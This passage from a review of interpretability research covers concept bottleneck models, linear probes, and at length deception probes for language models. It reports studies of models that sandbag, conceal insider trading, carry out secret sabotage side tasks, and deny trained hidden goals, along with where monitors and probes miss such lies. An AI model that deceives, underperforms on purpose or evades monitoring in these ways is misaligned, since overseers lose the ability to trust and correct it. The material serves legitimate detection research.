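| Joint model | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
| Independent model, separate annotations | 32.8% | 26.4% | 85.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 82.5% |

Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less than half the time, which is worse than a coin toss. That comparison is a little unfair, because a unit that rarely gives a positive output will also score below 50%. Stronger evidence is that the two models with the best ordinary accuracy predicted the removed attribute more often than the new one. Generated pictures may look odd to a network trained on photographs, but that alone wouldn't explain this result.

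In November 2026, Alshami and colleagues repeated the test on six concept bottleneck models, five of them with a concept accuracy of 95% or 96%. The models predicted the new attribute in 28% to 34% of cases and the removed one in 39% to 50%. Their concept embedding model predicted the removed attribute 48% of the time, compared with 13% for the one Bader and colleagues tested, so the details of training evidently matter a lot.

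Engineers can also train a model on where the concept appears in the picture. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) describes a model trained on annotated regions as well as concept annotations. For regions smaller than 1% of the picture, its hit rate was 83.8%, compared with 38.8% to 52.1% for three other concept models. Removing the training on regions sharply reduced the model's overall agreement with the annotated regions. Training on regions requires someone to mark them, and a unit that responds to the wing might still respond to the wrong property of it.

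### When another model supplies the annotations

Few datasets include human annotations of concepts, so many newer systems get concept annotations from vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compared annotations from three such models with human annotations. CLIP measures how similar a picture is to a phrase, Grounding DINO looks for a named object and draws a box around it, and LLaVA answers questions about a picture. Each cell gives average precision, then average recall.

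| Annotator | Simple 3D shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32%, 30% | 58%, 65% | 53%, 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18%, 64% | 56%, 54% | 97%, 90% |
| LLaVA | 13%, 13% | 69%, 67% | 92%, 66% |

Surprisingly, the annotating models did worst on the simplest pictures, perhaps because their training data included few synthetic scenes. A model trained on poor annotations could still answer accurately. On the shapes, a label-free model trained with CLIP scored 0.96 out of 1 on its answers but only 0.31 on its concepts, while a model trained on human annotations scored 0.99 on both. The annotating models are small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones may do better.

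Models used to annotate photographs can have the same weakness as the bird models. Bader and colleagues had six CLIP-type models choose among the possible attributes in their altered pictures. The models chose the new attribute 39% to 47% of the time, compared with 92% for people, and the removed attribute 18% to 27% of the time. Random guessing would pick either one 9% of the time. A concept model trained on such annotations could learn to rely on the species even if every photograph were annotated separately.

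Missing labels are a further source of error. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), people checked 453 pairs of concepts and images. They agreed with 90.7% of the concepts that the detector OWLv2 had marked as present. But they also found 72.9% of a sample of concepts that the trained model responded to strongly but that OWLv2 had not been used to look for. Training that treats every unmarked concept as absent would penalise the model for many correct detections.

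The most damaging results come from replacing the concepts with random words. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, did this with a system that assigns each concept to certain classes in advance and uses Grounding DINO to search for it only in pictures of those classes. On the birds, the system nearly matched an ordinary network's accuracy with only one or two concepts per prediction, whether it used real concepts or random words. A unit trained to respond only to pictures of one species in effect detects that species, whatever its label.

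When the researchers ran the detector for every concept on every picture, accuracy fell for both real concepts and random words, and real concepts did slightly better than random words when each prediction used few concepts. Their own method did better still. It extracts features from a trained network, then uses GPT-4.1 to name them and to label about 1,000 pictures for each concept, drawn from across the classes. With about five concepts per prediction, it identified 73.7% of the birds, compared with 76.7% for the original network, and clearly beat random words. With ten or more, random words did about as well.

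## Probes: classifiers that read a correlated feature instead of the labelled one

A probe, unlike a concept unit, is not part of the model. Researchers freeze the finished model and fit the probe to the activations h that one layer produces for labelled examples, often thousands of numbers per example. For a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe uses the same formula as a typical concept unit:

probability of "yes" = σ(v·h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

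Training adjusts only the weights v and the constant b to give the correct labels high probabilities. The weights also define the direction in activation space in which the probe's output rises fastest.

People tend to draw three conclusions from an accurate probe, any of which can be false while the others are true: the activations contain the information, the direction v represents the concept, and the model uses the information. For example, a model may contain information it never uses, and the direction of a probe labelled "red" may represent circles.

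### Comparing a probe with one trained on random labels

Even the first conclusion is uncertain, because a flexible probe can learn a task by itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

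| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference "selectivity", a term unrelated to ablation here. The two probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with a hidden layer could have got most of its score by memorising words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

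*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind the random-label baseline, that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its probing method got 74.48% of the random tags right, although another test suggested that the method learned little by itself. ELMo's activations contain information about which word they represent, so they could also contribute to success on random labels.

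A "red" probe that reads "circle" would do much better on the real labels than on random ones, because shape predicts the real labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, therefore goes too far in taking a large difference between the two scores as a sign that the activations encode the labelled property.

Researchers can design a control for a particular correlated feature if they already suspect it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Transplants of early states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes at the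 main layers beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other. Position therefore cannot fully explain the probes' accuracy, but other correlated features might.

### Removing the information to see whether the model uses it

To test the third conclusion, researchers can delete what the probe reads and run the rest of the model. If u is v scaled to length 1, this step removes the probe's direction from the activations:

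h′ = h − (h·u)u

Other directions may still carry the same information. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains a new probe on h′, removes its direction too, and repeats until a linear probe does hardly better than always giving the most common label. The paper applies this method to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and removes the same number of random directions as a control.

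| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, nothing removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |

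Elazar and colleagues removed information about individual linguistic properties from BERT's representations and measured how well it still predicted words. A probe can detect the start of a phrase fairly well, yet BERT predicted words just as accurately without that information. Removing part of speech made its predictions much less accurate. The result for grammatical role is hard to interpret, because the method removed 738 directions and removing as many random ones reduced accuracy almost as much. The study found no correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and how much removing that property hurt BERT's predictions, though it compared only six properties.

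In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as it usually is during BERT's training, removing the start-of-phrase information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may therefore use the start-of-phrase information slightly.

Many studies remove only the first probe's direction, which isn't enough to ensure that the information is gone. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example in which a model stores the same bit y twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy, deleting its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. The model's performance may then fall or stay the same, depending on which copy it uses, so neither result shows whether it needs y. Jiang recommends training a new probe after every removal to check for remaining information.

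In small networks trained to track whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of 1s, or to combine a series of permutations, removing one direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Removing many directions reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten cases, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 4%. These probes read the quantity the network had to output, so it would be surprising if the network did not depend on it. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read, so the model may still have the information in another form.

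### How a probe for gender can damage a profession classifier

Repeated removal has a different problem when the labelled concept is correlated with the model's task, because the probe can then rely on task features even when the concept's own features would give it 100% accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, assuming that the activations keep the two kinds of feature separate, which should make probing easy.

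The reason is that training also affects how far the examples are from the probe's decision boundary. With enough training on perfectly separable data, a linear probe approaches the boundary whose nearest examples are as far away as possible. Suppose a network has one feature for gender and one for profession, and the probe learns gender from four people:

| Person | Gender feature | Profession feature | Distance, gender only | Distance, both features equally |
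|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Woman | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Man | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Man | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

A probe that uses gender alone and a probe that gives gender and profession equal weight both classify everyone correctly. But the nearest person is 1 from the boundary with the first probe and 1.41 with the second, so training favours the second. The two people who are hardest to classify, with gender features of 1 and −1, each have a profession feature with the same sign as their gender feature. This is enough to make the probe use profession, even though the professions are evenly divided between men and women.

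Removing the mixed probe's direction, as in amnesic probing, changes one person's features from (2, 1) to (0.5, −0.5) and another's from (−2, 1) to (−1.5, 1.5). Their profession features were equal before the removal but now have opposite signs. A classifier that used only the profession feature would now assign them different professions because of their gender.

Kumar and colleagues looked for this failure in trained networks. One network had to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the unwanted concept was sentence length. They kept sentence length constant during training so that the network would not learn to use it. Then they trained probes for sentence length on datasets with different values of κ, the fraction of examples in which the task label and the length label agree.

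With κ = 0.5, meaning no correlation, the probe was about 50% accurate, as it should be when the activations don't contain the concept. Its accuracy rose with κ. If the activations reveal only whether a sentence contains a number word, a probe can predict "long" whenever there is one and be right a fraction κ of the time. At κ = 0.8, that gives 80% accuracy on a concept the activations don't contain. The researchers found the same pattern in a network that detects contradictions between sentences, with negation words such as "never" as the concept.

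Repeatedly removing the concept eventually reduced accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing, at every value of κ in the number-word task and at every value except 0.5 in the contradiction task. These networks didn't use the concept, so removing it should not have affected them. Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem. At κ = 0.8, when the number-word network's accuracy began to fall, changing the sentence's length changed its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

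Someone using amnesic probing would see the drop in accuracy and could wrongly conclude that the network had relied on sentence length. The random-direction control would not reveal the mistake, but a second control from Elazar and colleagues might. They give the true value of the deleted property back to the model, retrain its last layers and check whether performance recovers. Giving back sentence length would not fully restore the ability to detect number words unless length and the presence of number words were perfectly correlated. In BERT, this control restored performance for part of speech but not for grammatical role, where accuracy recovered only to 73.8%.

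### Probes trained on their own mistakes

In image networks, researchers call the direction v a concept activation vector and often use it to explain the network's decisions. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how much such directions owe to correlated features by building probes that had never been trained on the concept. They used ResNet50, a network trained to classify photographs, and 148 kinds of object. For "horse", the procedure was:

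1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on other pictures without horses and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Train a second probe to distinguish these 50 false positives from ordinary pictures without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same new pictures, half of which contain horses.

The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the deliberately misaligned ones 74%, where chance is 50%. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. Computer-generated pictures that strongly activated the "car" probe showed vegetation and pieces of road.

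The 74% figure is strong evidence that accuracy alone can't establish what a probe reads. The similarity is harder to interpret because the second probe learned to reproduce the first one's mistakes, so some resemblance was inevitable. Some false positives may also have contained objects that look like the concept, such as a truck for "car", and not just a typical background.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three better measures. Hard accuracy is accuracy on pictures with randomly replaced backgrounds. The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence for the concept that comes from the object itself. Augmentation robustness measures how little the activations shift along the probe's direction under changes that don't affect the concept, such as flipping the picture or adding noise.

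| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Trained on outlines of the object | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Ordinary, same weights at every position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Outlines, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

The ordinary probe did little better than chance once the background no longer helped identify the concept. Part of the drop may be because pasted backgrounds make images look unnatural, but the probes trained on outlines lost much less. Using the same weights at every position in the image also helped, because it prevents a probe from relying on where a feature appears, such as sky in a top corner. Robustness was above 0.9 for every method, but this is less informative than it seems, because with so many dimensions even a random direction would be almost perpendicular to most changes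 and score close to 1.

The directions were somewhat related to their concepts. Moving the activations slightly along the "dog" direction raised the predicted probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes.

### Better data and causal tests

Correlated concepts can produce nearly identical directions. *ICON decomposition* (2026) gives an example from a collection of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties appear together almost only on men. Steering an image generator along the "necktie" direction also added facial hair such as moustaches.

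The obvious remedy is to train the probe on data in which the concepts vary independently. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using generated sentences labelled for tense, voice, sentiment and subject. Each probe detected its intended concept accurately and performed at chance on the others. When they correlated two concepts in the training data, the probes continued to perform this well until the correlation reached about 0.5.

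The gender example shows that equal numbers may not be enough. Counterfactual pairs, which differ only in the concept, are safer. Suppose the example also included a man with features (−1, 1) and a woman with features (1, −1), the counterparts of the two hardest cases. Any weight on profession would now move someone closer to the boundary, so the best probe would use gender alone. Kumar and colleagues recommend counterfactual data for similar reasons, but note that the pairs must cover every aspect of the concept.

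A causal test can then show whether the model responds to the direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) studied birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B. The researchers gave the model 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", recorded its activations at the end of the name, and fitted linear probes to predict the year. To test a direction, they took the activations for someone born in, say, the 1920s and replaced only the part along that direction with the value for someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses the direction for birth years, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s.

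The result depended on how they fitted the probe. Across directions in which the activations vary independently, the weight on each direction is

w = covariance with the birth year / (variance of the activations + λ/n)

where n is the number of prompts and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a direction with a chance covariance of 0.01 and a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 100, while one with a covariance of 1 and a variance of 2 gets only 0.5. With λ = 10,000, as in the best probe, the weights become 0.008 and 0.31. The penalty therefore stops the probe from relying mainly on directions that barely vary.

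| Direction | Error in reading the year | Error after the swap | Angle to the causally trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Probe with penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Trained directly on the effects of swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The errors are mean squared errors, in decades squared for the swap. The probe without a penalty read the year most accurately but had no effect on the model, since its swap error of 13.7 is the same as the error with no swap. The probe with a penalty reduced the typical error from 3.7 decades to 2.7, nearly as much as the direction trained for the swap. Testing the probes on new names would have exposed the unpenalised probe's failure here, but a test on new data would not have done so in a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also studied, because the unpenalised probe read new data about ten times more accurately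 than the penalised one and still had almost no effect.

This is good evidence that Llama-2-7B uses something close to the penalised probe's direction when it predicts birth years, although the control is partial and the result comes from one language model. It doesn't fully establish what the direction represents, because a direction for "old-fashioned name" might also shift the predicted decade. The researchers didn't report whether the swap changed the model's other outputs about the person.

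El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result for counting in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*. They trained probes on generated pictures, with equal numbers of examples for each count from one to nine. They then used directions taken from the probe to push the model's activations from its wrong count towards the correct one. This improved accuracy on all four sets of pictures, while random directions made it worse. But the objects had a fixed size, so more objects also covered more of the picture. The probe might have read covered area instead of number, and a test with objects of varying size could distinguish the two.

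Steering a feature that detects one concept can also change other concepts. Mueller and colleagues also studied features from sparse autoencoders, most of which responded to a single concept. Steering the best feature for each concept often changed other concepts too. A probe's direction also doesn't reliably identify the features that affect the model's behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, showed this for a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones, and their result raises the same concern about probes meant to detect lying and deception.

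## Deception probes: what the detectors respond to

A reader will expect a probe labelled "deception" to give a high output when a model tries to mislead someone by making a statement it knows is false. People can usually check whether the statement is false, but they can't easily check what the model knows or is trying to do. Like other probes, a deception probe may instead respond to a correlated feature, such as a request to play a dishonest character.

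### Pretending to be honest or deceptive

Much of this research builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which studied the language model Llama 3.3 70B. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how that study trained its probe. The researchers entered the same simple fact, such as one about the blue whale, as the model's answer under two instructions. One told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other told it to pretend to be a deceptive person. They then trained a linear probe to identify from the activations which instruction the model had received.

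The answer was the same both times, and the researchers discarded the activations for its last five tokens. After "The blue whale is the", the sentence could still turn out true or false, so the probe had to rely on the effect of the instruction. The probe is meant to detect an intention to deceive, but one that only detected a request for deception in the prompt would do equally well in training. The researchers trained a second probe on role-play in which the model plays characters with a motive to lie.

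The probes achieved an AUC above 0.96 on richer scenarios, including ones in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). With a threshold meant to flag only 1% of honest answers to everyday requests, the probes reportedly caught at least 96% of the deceptive answers in these scenarios.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code. The probe scores an answer by averaging over the answer's tokens, but the code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens. With a threshold based on averages, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

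Because AUC measures only ranking, a probe with a high AUC can still detect poorly at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the falsified runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the limit was 1%.

In that experiment the agent was a Gemini model, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the agent's transcripts afterwards and had not falsified anything itself. The probe must therefore have detected how GLM-4.7-Flash represented another model's behaviour, rather than an intention to deceive in GLM-4.7-Flash.

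### Sarcasm, games and rehearsed lies

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested both of the original Llama probes on answers that resemble deception but aren't meant to mislead anyone. In the recital test, for example, the model plays a student in a rehearsal and repeats a line it has been given, "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." All the answers count as honest, so any answer a probe flags as deceptive is a false positive.

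| Situation | False positives, paired-instruction probe | False positives, role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic answers | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| A game of "wrong answers only" | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| An actor reciting a character's lie | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| A medieval peasant's beliefs | 4% | 96% |
| A visiting alien's beliefs | below 36% | below 36% |
| Translating a character's lie | below 36% | below 36% |
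| Paraphrasing a character's lie | below 36% | below 36% |

These results show that the probes don't specifically detect deception as most people understand the word. Both probes flagged nearly every answer in a game of "wrong answers only", where the person answering isn't trying to fool the other player.

It is harder to say what the probes do detect. The first three rows are consistent with probes that detect statements the model knows to be false. Such probes could still be useful under a narrower label. But when the model played a peasant, it claimed that the human eye can see evil spirits. The model presumably knows this is false, yet the paired-instruction probe flagged only 4% of the peasant's answers. The role-play probe flagged 96% of them, so it may respond partly to whether the model is playing a character. However, it flagged far fewer of the alien's answers, perhaps because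 some of them were true, such as that Russia is the largest country.

The low rates for translation and paraphrase suggest that a lie in the text isn't enough to trigger either probe. However, in the published examples the model surrounds the lie with honest remarks about its translation or paraphrase, and averaging over the whole answer would dilute any signal from the lie. Gupta and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for other probe designs, training data or models.

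### One shared signal, or many things under one label?

If the original probes respond to the wrong things, one possible reason is that "deception" covers too much for a single probe. To investigate this, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, mainly on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller language model. They varied the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the facts for 2.5%.

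The paper concludes that the probes capture an intention to deceive and not the content of the statements. The figures support the claim about content better than the claim about intention, because a probe that recognised the wording of a prompt would also depend heavily on the instructions.

They then wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, from white lies to forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

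| Instructions used to train the probe | Mean AUC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| General: "honest" and "deceptive" person | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific pair for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each winning probe after seeing the results. But luck doesn't fully explain the differences between probes. When the researchers split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

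The general probe did worst on a test that uses social pressure to get the model to contradict facts it has learned. Its AUC there was 0.374, so it usually gave honest answers higher scores than deceptive ones. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered an awkward question about the 737 MAX. The general probe flagged the answer, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not. The researchers suggest that the general probe may flag true answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

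The study tested whether each of its 16 specialised probes detects its own type of deception, using a separate generated test set for each type. For 8 types, the matched probe ranked in the top three, compared with about 3 types expected if the probes had ranked at random. The matched probe also beat the general one on 12 types. However, many probes scored highly on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, so the evasion probe's AUC of 0.999 on evasion doesn't show that it detects evasion in particular.

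The probes' scores also fell into groups. Those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85. Another six, including bluffing, concealment and overt lies, had an average correlation of 0.53, and the probe for counterfeiting was unlike any other. Control probes, trained on non-deceptive behaviour such as joking or role-play, formed a separate group. This looks more like a few overlapping signals than one signal or 16 separate ones.

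### Lies on request and lies with a motive

Most training examples contain deception that someone asked for, but the deception people worry about is usually uninstructed. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt stated a fact and then asked about it. Prompts in the instructed set also told the model to be honest or deceptive, while those in the spontaneous set only gave it an incentive to deceive.

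| Training examples | Test examples | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

Training on spontaneous deception transferred better than training on instructed deception. This may be partly because instructed deception is easier to detect, but that can't explain the gap between 0.981 and 0.918, because both figures come from the same kind of test.

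The directions for spontaneous and instructed deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. At a cosine of 0.52, the component of one direction along the other accounts for 27% (0.52²) of its squared length. The two kinds of deception therefore share something in the activations, but their directions also differ substantially.

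The shared part seems to concern deception in general more than its type. Luikham trained a probe on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. The probe correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but 99.5% of the honest answers. The label "deceptive" therefore carried over to the new setting much better than "fabrication" or "omission".

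Adding these directions to the activations also changed the model's behavior, but the direction that changed it most was not the best one for detection. On spontaneous prompts, the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score, judged by another AI model, from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the spontaneous direction raised it only to 46. Both directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception had an AUC of 0.60. These results come from one model, and the judge agreed with a human rater on about 85% of fabrication ratings.

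In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) provide evidence that a probe can miss a useful signal in its training data. They trained probes on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They found the 100 perpendicular directions along which the training activations vary most (the principal components). They then added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved performance on the new scenario.

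| Components available to the probe | AUC, report on insider trading | AUC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen using the new scenario's labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The search needed only 8 to 15 components on average. The role-play examples still determined the probe's weights, so they contained a signal that transfers. But an ordinary role-play probe relied most on the wrong components. The gender probe that also used profession had a similar fault.

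Engineers can't run this search without labelled examples of the kind of deception they want to detect. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model describe how the training examples scoring highest and lowest on each component differed, and judge whether that difference would apply elsewhere. The 19 components it rated highest closed 78% of the gap for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging.

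### Training on 163,016 transcripts

The best evidence that deception probes can detect more than surface cues comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026). *Telling FIBS* trains probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", meaning statements the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. This definition excludes misleading statements that are true.

Their FIBS dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of them contain a knowing falsehood. In nearly every case the truth is either stated earlier in the transcript or well known. About three quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question to an existing conversation:

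| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Honest |
| True | No | Falsehood |
| False | Yes | Falsehood |
| False | No | Honest |

If the four cases are equally common, neither the truth of the first answer nor the word "yes" predicts the label by itself, so a probe has to detect whether the reply fits the answer. This makes the dataset much harder to solve with a shortcut than one that always pairs deception with an instruction to deceive.

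The comparison covered four probe designs, all of which read six layers of the model. The linear ensemble averages the outputs of one linear probe per layer at the last token, and the MLP ensemble does the same with small neural networks. The EFC probe reads every token of the last exchange, using the average activations and how they vary together. The axial probe is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers.

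At test time, the researchers usually append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and score the transcript twice, once with "Yes" as the reply and once with "No". They use the difference between the two scores, which should cancel much of the effect of the topic or tone, since both versions share them.

One test used AI agents that sometimes had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task during legitimate work. On two collections of such tasks, the best probes had AUCs of 98.7% and 98.0%, slightly above the 97.7% and 97.6% of the best language models that monitored only the visible actions. The gap was larger at a 1% false-positive rate, where the EFC probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than the monitor Kimi K3.

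The monitors' input did not include the secret instructions, but the agent's activations could reflect them, so some of the advantage of probing might come from detecting the instructions. However, the steps counted as harmless included those before an agent began its side task, and a probe that responded only to the instructions would have flagged those steps too.

### Political falsehoods and misleading hints

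The probes also did well where the transcript doesn't reveal what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked six models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions, on which such models often repeat the government's position. All four probe designs had an AUC of at least 98% in every model except the smallest, Qwen3.5-2B, where they scored between 61% and 80%.

These figures apply only to clear-cut cases. Another AI model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for deceptiveness, and the researchers used only answers rated above 90 or below 10, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The honest answers also came from 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, depending on the model, so differences in subject may have helped the probes distinguish them from the deceptive ones. The rating establishes that an answer is false, but not that the model believes it is false.

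Performance also varied more at a fixed threshold. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms on the training data, the axial probe flagged all of Kimi K3's deceptive answers and none of its honest ones. The linear ensemble flagged only 17% of the deceptive answers, despite its high AUC.

Another test checked the model's belief more directly. The researchers kept only multiple-choice questions that the model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint pointing either to that answer or to a different one. They looked for cases in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. In the Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe distinguished sincere from insincere answers almost perfectly, as measured by AUC. So did the model's relative probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to the follow-up question, without any probe.

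### The same denial, true or false

Researchers can also train a model to pursue a goal and deny having it. Cooney and colleagues built 13 such models, including some that secretly assume the user is a woman and others that deliberately fail at maths in English. Earlier detection methods did badly on them. A Goldowsky-Dill-type probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt to 0.52 on these models' lies. Balanced accuracy averages the detection rates for lies and honest answers, so guessing scores 0.50. The probe's AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so much of the failure came from a threshold that didn't suit the new cases.

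Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of these models and one of their own. They compared each model's denials of its real goal with its denials of goals it didn't have.

| Model's hidden behaviour | Axial probe, AUC | Lies caught at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% |
| Steers users towards animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% |
| Flatters apparent Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% |
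| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 37% |
| Promotes itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% |
| Fails at maths in English | 0.63 | 5% |

Most of these AUCs are impressive, because the probe was trained mainly on falsehoods that are apparent from the transcript. The median detection rate is a more modest 40%. On average, the models' own "yes" and "no" probabilities did about as well as the probe.

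The Bird Labs model allows a well-controlled comparison because it pursues its goal only when a line in the prompt identifies the user as a business customer, but denies the goal either way. When the line identified a free user, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials at the same threshold, so it responds to something besides the wording of the denial. Someone who questions the model as a free user could therefore miss the hidden goal completely.

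The probe clearly failed on the maths model. The researchers suggest that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when it denies having it. Its written reasoning tends to describe it as "trained to" underperform, whereas another model's reasoning includes outright statements that it knows the user's gender. A separate model trained to answer questions about activations also caught only 6% of the maths model's lies. When the researchers put an example of the model's deliberate failure earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUC rose from 63% to 93%.

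This explanation is plausible, but the evidence doesn't settle it. The researchers kept only denials for which the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden goal, although they removed that reasoning before applying the probe. Also, when the conversation already contains a wrong answer, the denial contradicts the transcript, as most falsehoods in FIBS do. The rise to 93% could mean that the model's belief had changed, or only that the denials had become more like the falsehoods in FIBS.

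### Who decides what the model believes?

The maths model illustrates a general problem of ground truth. To test a detector fairly, experimenters need cases in which they know what the model believes and, if the label is "deception", what it intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough such cases.

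They compare some AI behaviour to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. Watching what it does when the owner is obviously sceptical would help to show which. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be trying to mislead her, or it may simply have learned a habit. A probe that detects the habit might not detect a planned lie.

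Role-play is ambiguous too, because a model that plays a liar may only be following instructions. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so an answer that looks like a lie may be sincere. Mistakes in the test material add to the ambiguity. Gupta and colleagues found that 27 of the 150 scenarios in DeceptionBench, a test of deceptive behaviour, left out a fact that the model needed. In one, the model had to write a brochure advertising guaranteed overseas internships. According to the grading notes, the internships didn't exist, but the prompt omitted this.

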